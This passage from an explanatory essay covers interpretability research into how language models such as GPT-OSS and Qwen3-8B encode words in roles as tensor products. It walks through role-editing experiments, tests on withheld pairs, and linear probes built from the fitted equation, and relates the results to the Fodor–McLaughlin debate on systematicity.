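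In this test, the equation for each word's vector included all the earlier words of the problem, each with a role that depended on the positions of both words. The researchers wrote a program to assign the positions, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list called *x*". The result is strong evidence about the format in which GPT-OSS represents this structure, but it doesn't show how the model works the structure out, because the positions came from the researchers' program.

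### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

If a sentence's vector is a sum of contributions from its words, we should be able to edit one contribution without changing the others. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", "clever" is the subject adjective. McCoy and colleagues subtract the contribution for "clever" in that role and add the one for "clever" as object adjective. The model should then produce the output it would give for "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

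| Edit in GPT-OSS | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Move an adjective to the other noun | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause to the other noun | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase to the other noun | 89.2% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Average over all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3% |

The first three rows come from a task in which the model had to put a sentence into the present tense. Moving a relative clause in this task also required the model to change a verb from singular to plural. In another test, edits that followed the sentence's structure worked well, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed.

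These edits changed many vectors at once, because each word leaves traces in the vectors of later words. When the researchers edited only the word's own vector, replacing one word with another worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mainly in that word's own vector and to spread the sentence's structure over many vectors. It is therefore unlikely to store the clever lawyer as an item in any single place.

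### Does the network really combine fillers and roles?

An equation can fit well even if the network doesn't combine fillers and roles. The network might instead have an unrelated direction for every pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", like the code with one direction per combination in the section on colours and shapes. The equation could fit that code too if its filler vectors had enough dimensions.

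To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs while fitting the equation. For example, they fitted it without any list that had C in third place, then used it to construct the vector for such a list. If the network had an unrelated direction for each pair, the equation would provide no basis for predicting the new one. With *n* new pairs in a list, the best strategy would then be to put the leftover letters in the empty places at random, which is right once in *n*! attempts, or one in six for three letters.

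The equation beat this baseline for every network except one small transformer and GPT-OSS on arithmetic, often by a wide margin. The standard was somewhat lenient, since the researchers counted the equation as successful if it beat the baseline for some values of *n*. But they also tried the method on artificial networks whose codes they knew, and the equation passed only when the code combined fillers and roles.

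The networks' training data included the withheld pairs, so the test examines how a network represents combinations it was trained on, not whether it can handle new ones. In earlier work by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues cite this work and suggest that a network may learn a systematic code for the combinations in its training data without learning to extend it to new ones.

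### A linear probe as unbinding

Unbinding is a weighted sum, and so is a linear probe. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, by Zhang Enyan and Thomas McCoy, uses this to derive a probe from a tensor product equation without training it on any labels. Suppose that a network's vector is *h* = *W*(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*, as before. The derivation has three steps:

1. Subtract *b* and undo *W*, which gives back the grid of numbers. If *W*⁺ is the table of weights that undoes *W*, the grid is *W*⁺(*h* − *b*).
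2. Multiply the grid by the unbinding vector *u*ⱼ, which gives the filler in role *j*.
3. Compare this filler with the vector of every possible filler, and choose the best match.

Each step consists of weighted sums, apart from the final choice, so we can merge them into one set of weights:

*W*_probe = *F*(*u*ⱼᵀ ⊗ *I*)*W*⁺ and *b*_probe = −*W*_probe *b*

*F* is the list of filler vectors, and *I* is the table that leaves a vector unchanged. In our example *W* also leaves a vector unchanged, and *b* is zero. To tell cats from dogs, we can subtract the second entry of the recovered filler from the first, which gives 1 for cats and −2 for dogs. Combining this subtraction with the unbinding vector (½, ½) gives the weights (½, ½, −½, −½). The unit that detected cats as the subject has the same weights, so the probe and the unit do the same calculation.

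Zhang and McCoy compared such constructed probes with ordinary trained ones on sentences like "the linguist will see the student". With 77 possible nouns, guessing would be right about 1% of the time. They tested ModernBERT and EmbeddingGemma, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, and the language model Qwen3-8B, which they probed at the full stop.

| Model | Word to identify | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
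|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT | object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| EmbeddingGemma | object | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | subject | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | object | 99.9% | 98.3% |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that probes for different roles may rely on a shared representation of each word, because the constructed probes for subject and object use the same filler vectors. The accuracy figures provide little support for this, because the filler vectors had at least 128 entries for only 82 words, so *W* could map "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" to two unrelated directions. Tests with withheld pairs are better evidence. In the three sentence-embedding models, the equation explained 95.1% of the variation in vectors for sentences with a withheld pair, compared with 97.3% for other new sentences.

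The derivation shows that a linear probe will succeed if a vector has this structure and its parts don't overlap too much, but not that a successful probe implies this structure. A probe can succeed for many other reasons, as it did on the raw pixels of the cartoon scenes.

A failed probe doesn't rule out the structure either. One of the small networks, a GRU, learned to reverse lists of six numbers perfectly, and it remained 99.96% accurate when the equation's vector replaced its own. Yet a trained linear probe identified the first number only 58.7% of the time, and the constructed probe did no better, although the rest of the network could recover that number. The network may store it in directions along which its vectors vary little, which both kinds of probe tend to neglect.

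The equation also leaves out a good deal for language models, explaining between 64% and 74% of the variation in their vectors at the full stop. The sentences differed only in subject, verb and object, and the equation could use any vector for each word in each role. Apart from imperfect fitting, the remaining 26% to 36% must therefore come from particular combinations of words, which a sum of separate contributions can't capture.

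### What is left of the 1990 argument?

Fodor and McLaughlin were right that a tensor product need not contain its fillers as separate items, but their inference that the fillers can't affect anything now looks wrong. When researchers change the contribution of one word in one role, GPT-OSS usually changes its answer to match. The isolated vector for "clever" may not appear anywhere in the model, but the word's contribution as an adjective of the subject is spread over numbers that later layers use.

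We find out whether one contribution to a vector matters by changing it and leaving the others alone, just as we would with a slot. If only the whole vector counted as a cause, and its contributions were our way of describing it, the same would be true of slots, since a later layer usually responds to all of them together. We can also use these edits to answer the objection that a vector can be decomposed in endless ways, because few of those decompositions would let us predict what the model does after an edit.

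The complaint about systematicity has held up better. Guarini could say that a tensor product network has to be systematic because its design multiplies any filler by any role. GPT-OSS, by contrast, learned its code in training, and the small networks that sorted letters learned a code without positions because their task didn't require any. Together with the hedgehog errors, this supports Fodor and McLaughlin's view that a neural network as such doesn't guarantee systematic thought. It doesn't settle whether people's thought is systematic as a matter of law. Hadley mentions evidence that young children's language isn't fully systematic at first.

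McCoy and colleagues side with Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbol systems closely but not exactly. They cite the 90.3% success rate of the edits, which would be 100% in a perfect symbol system. Some of the failed edits could instead be due to errors in the fitted equation. The unexplained variation in the language models' vectors also fits their argument, but nobody has shown what the models do with it.

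### Words in roles are not yet individuals

The fillers in all these experiments are types of item, such as the word "cat" or the letter Q. Roles can distinguish two instances of the same type, which is enough to pass the duplicates test. For example, "A cat chases a cat" has the rows (4, 0) and (2, 0), and unbinding recovers "cat" from each role. The lists of letters could also contain repeats, so those networks had to represent the same letter in two places.

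A tensor product can keep two objects of the same kind separate without tracking either one over time. In the earlier example with pills in boxes 0 and 3, Code Llama often lost one pill when the text removed the other. A tensor product of "pill" with each box would avoid that mistake, because subtracting the pill in box 0 leaves the pill in box 3 untouched. But the representation would stay exactly the same if the two pills traded boxes, because it records that each box contains a pill and has no part that stands for either pill.

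Mathematically, we could do better by giving each pill its own role vector, *p*₁ or *p*₂, and making the boxes the fillers. The scene is then box 0 ⊗ *p*₁ + box 3 ⊗ *p*₂, and it changes to box 3 ⊗ *p*₁ + box 0 ⊗ *p*₂ when the pills trade places. Each pill keeps its role vector when it moves, and we can add new facts about it in the same role. The sisters' form already works this way, with (1, 1) for the elder sister and (1, −1) for the younger. Such a role vector would be an object token, even though it need not appear as a separate term in the sum.

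Neither August 2026 study tested for such roles. The roles they tested are positions in a list, sentence, calculation or program. The Python task comes closest, because a variable such as *x* can have any list as its value. Edits that changed which variable a function received worked 96% of the time. But each variable was assigned only once, so the model never had to track a change in a variable's value.

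A linear probe could read the first pill's location by unbinding *p*₁ if the model used the same vector for the first pill in every text. If the vector differed between texts, a probe with fixed weights would fail, but the model could still recover the location if it also kept the matching unbinding vector.
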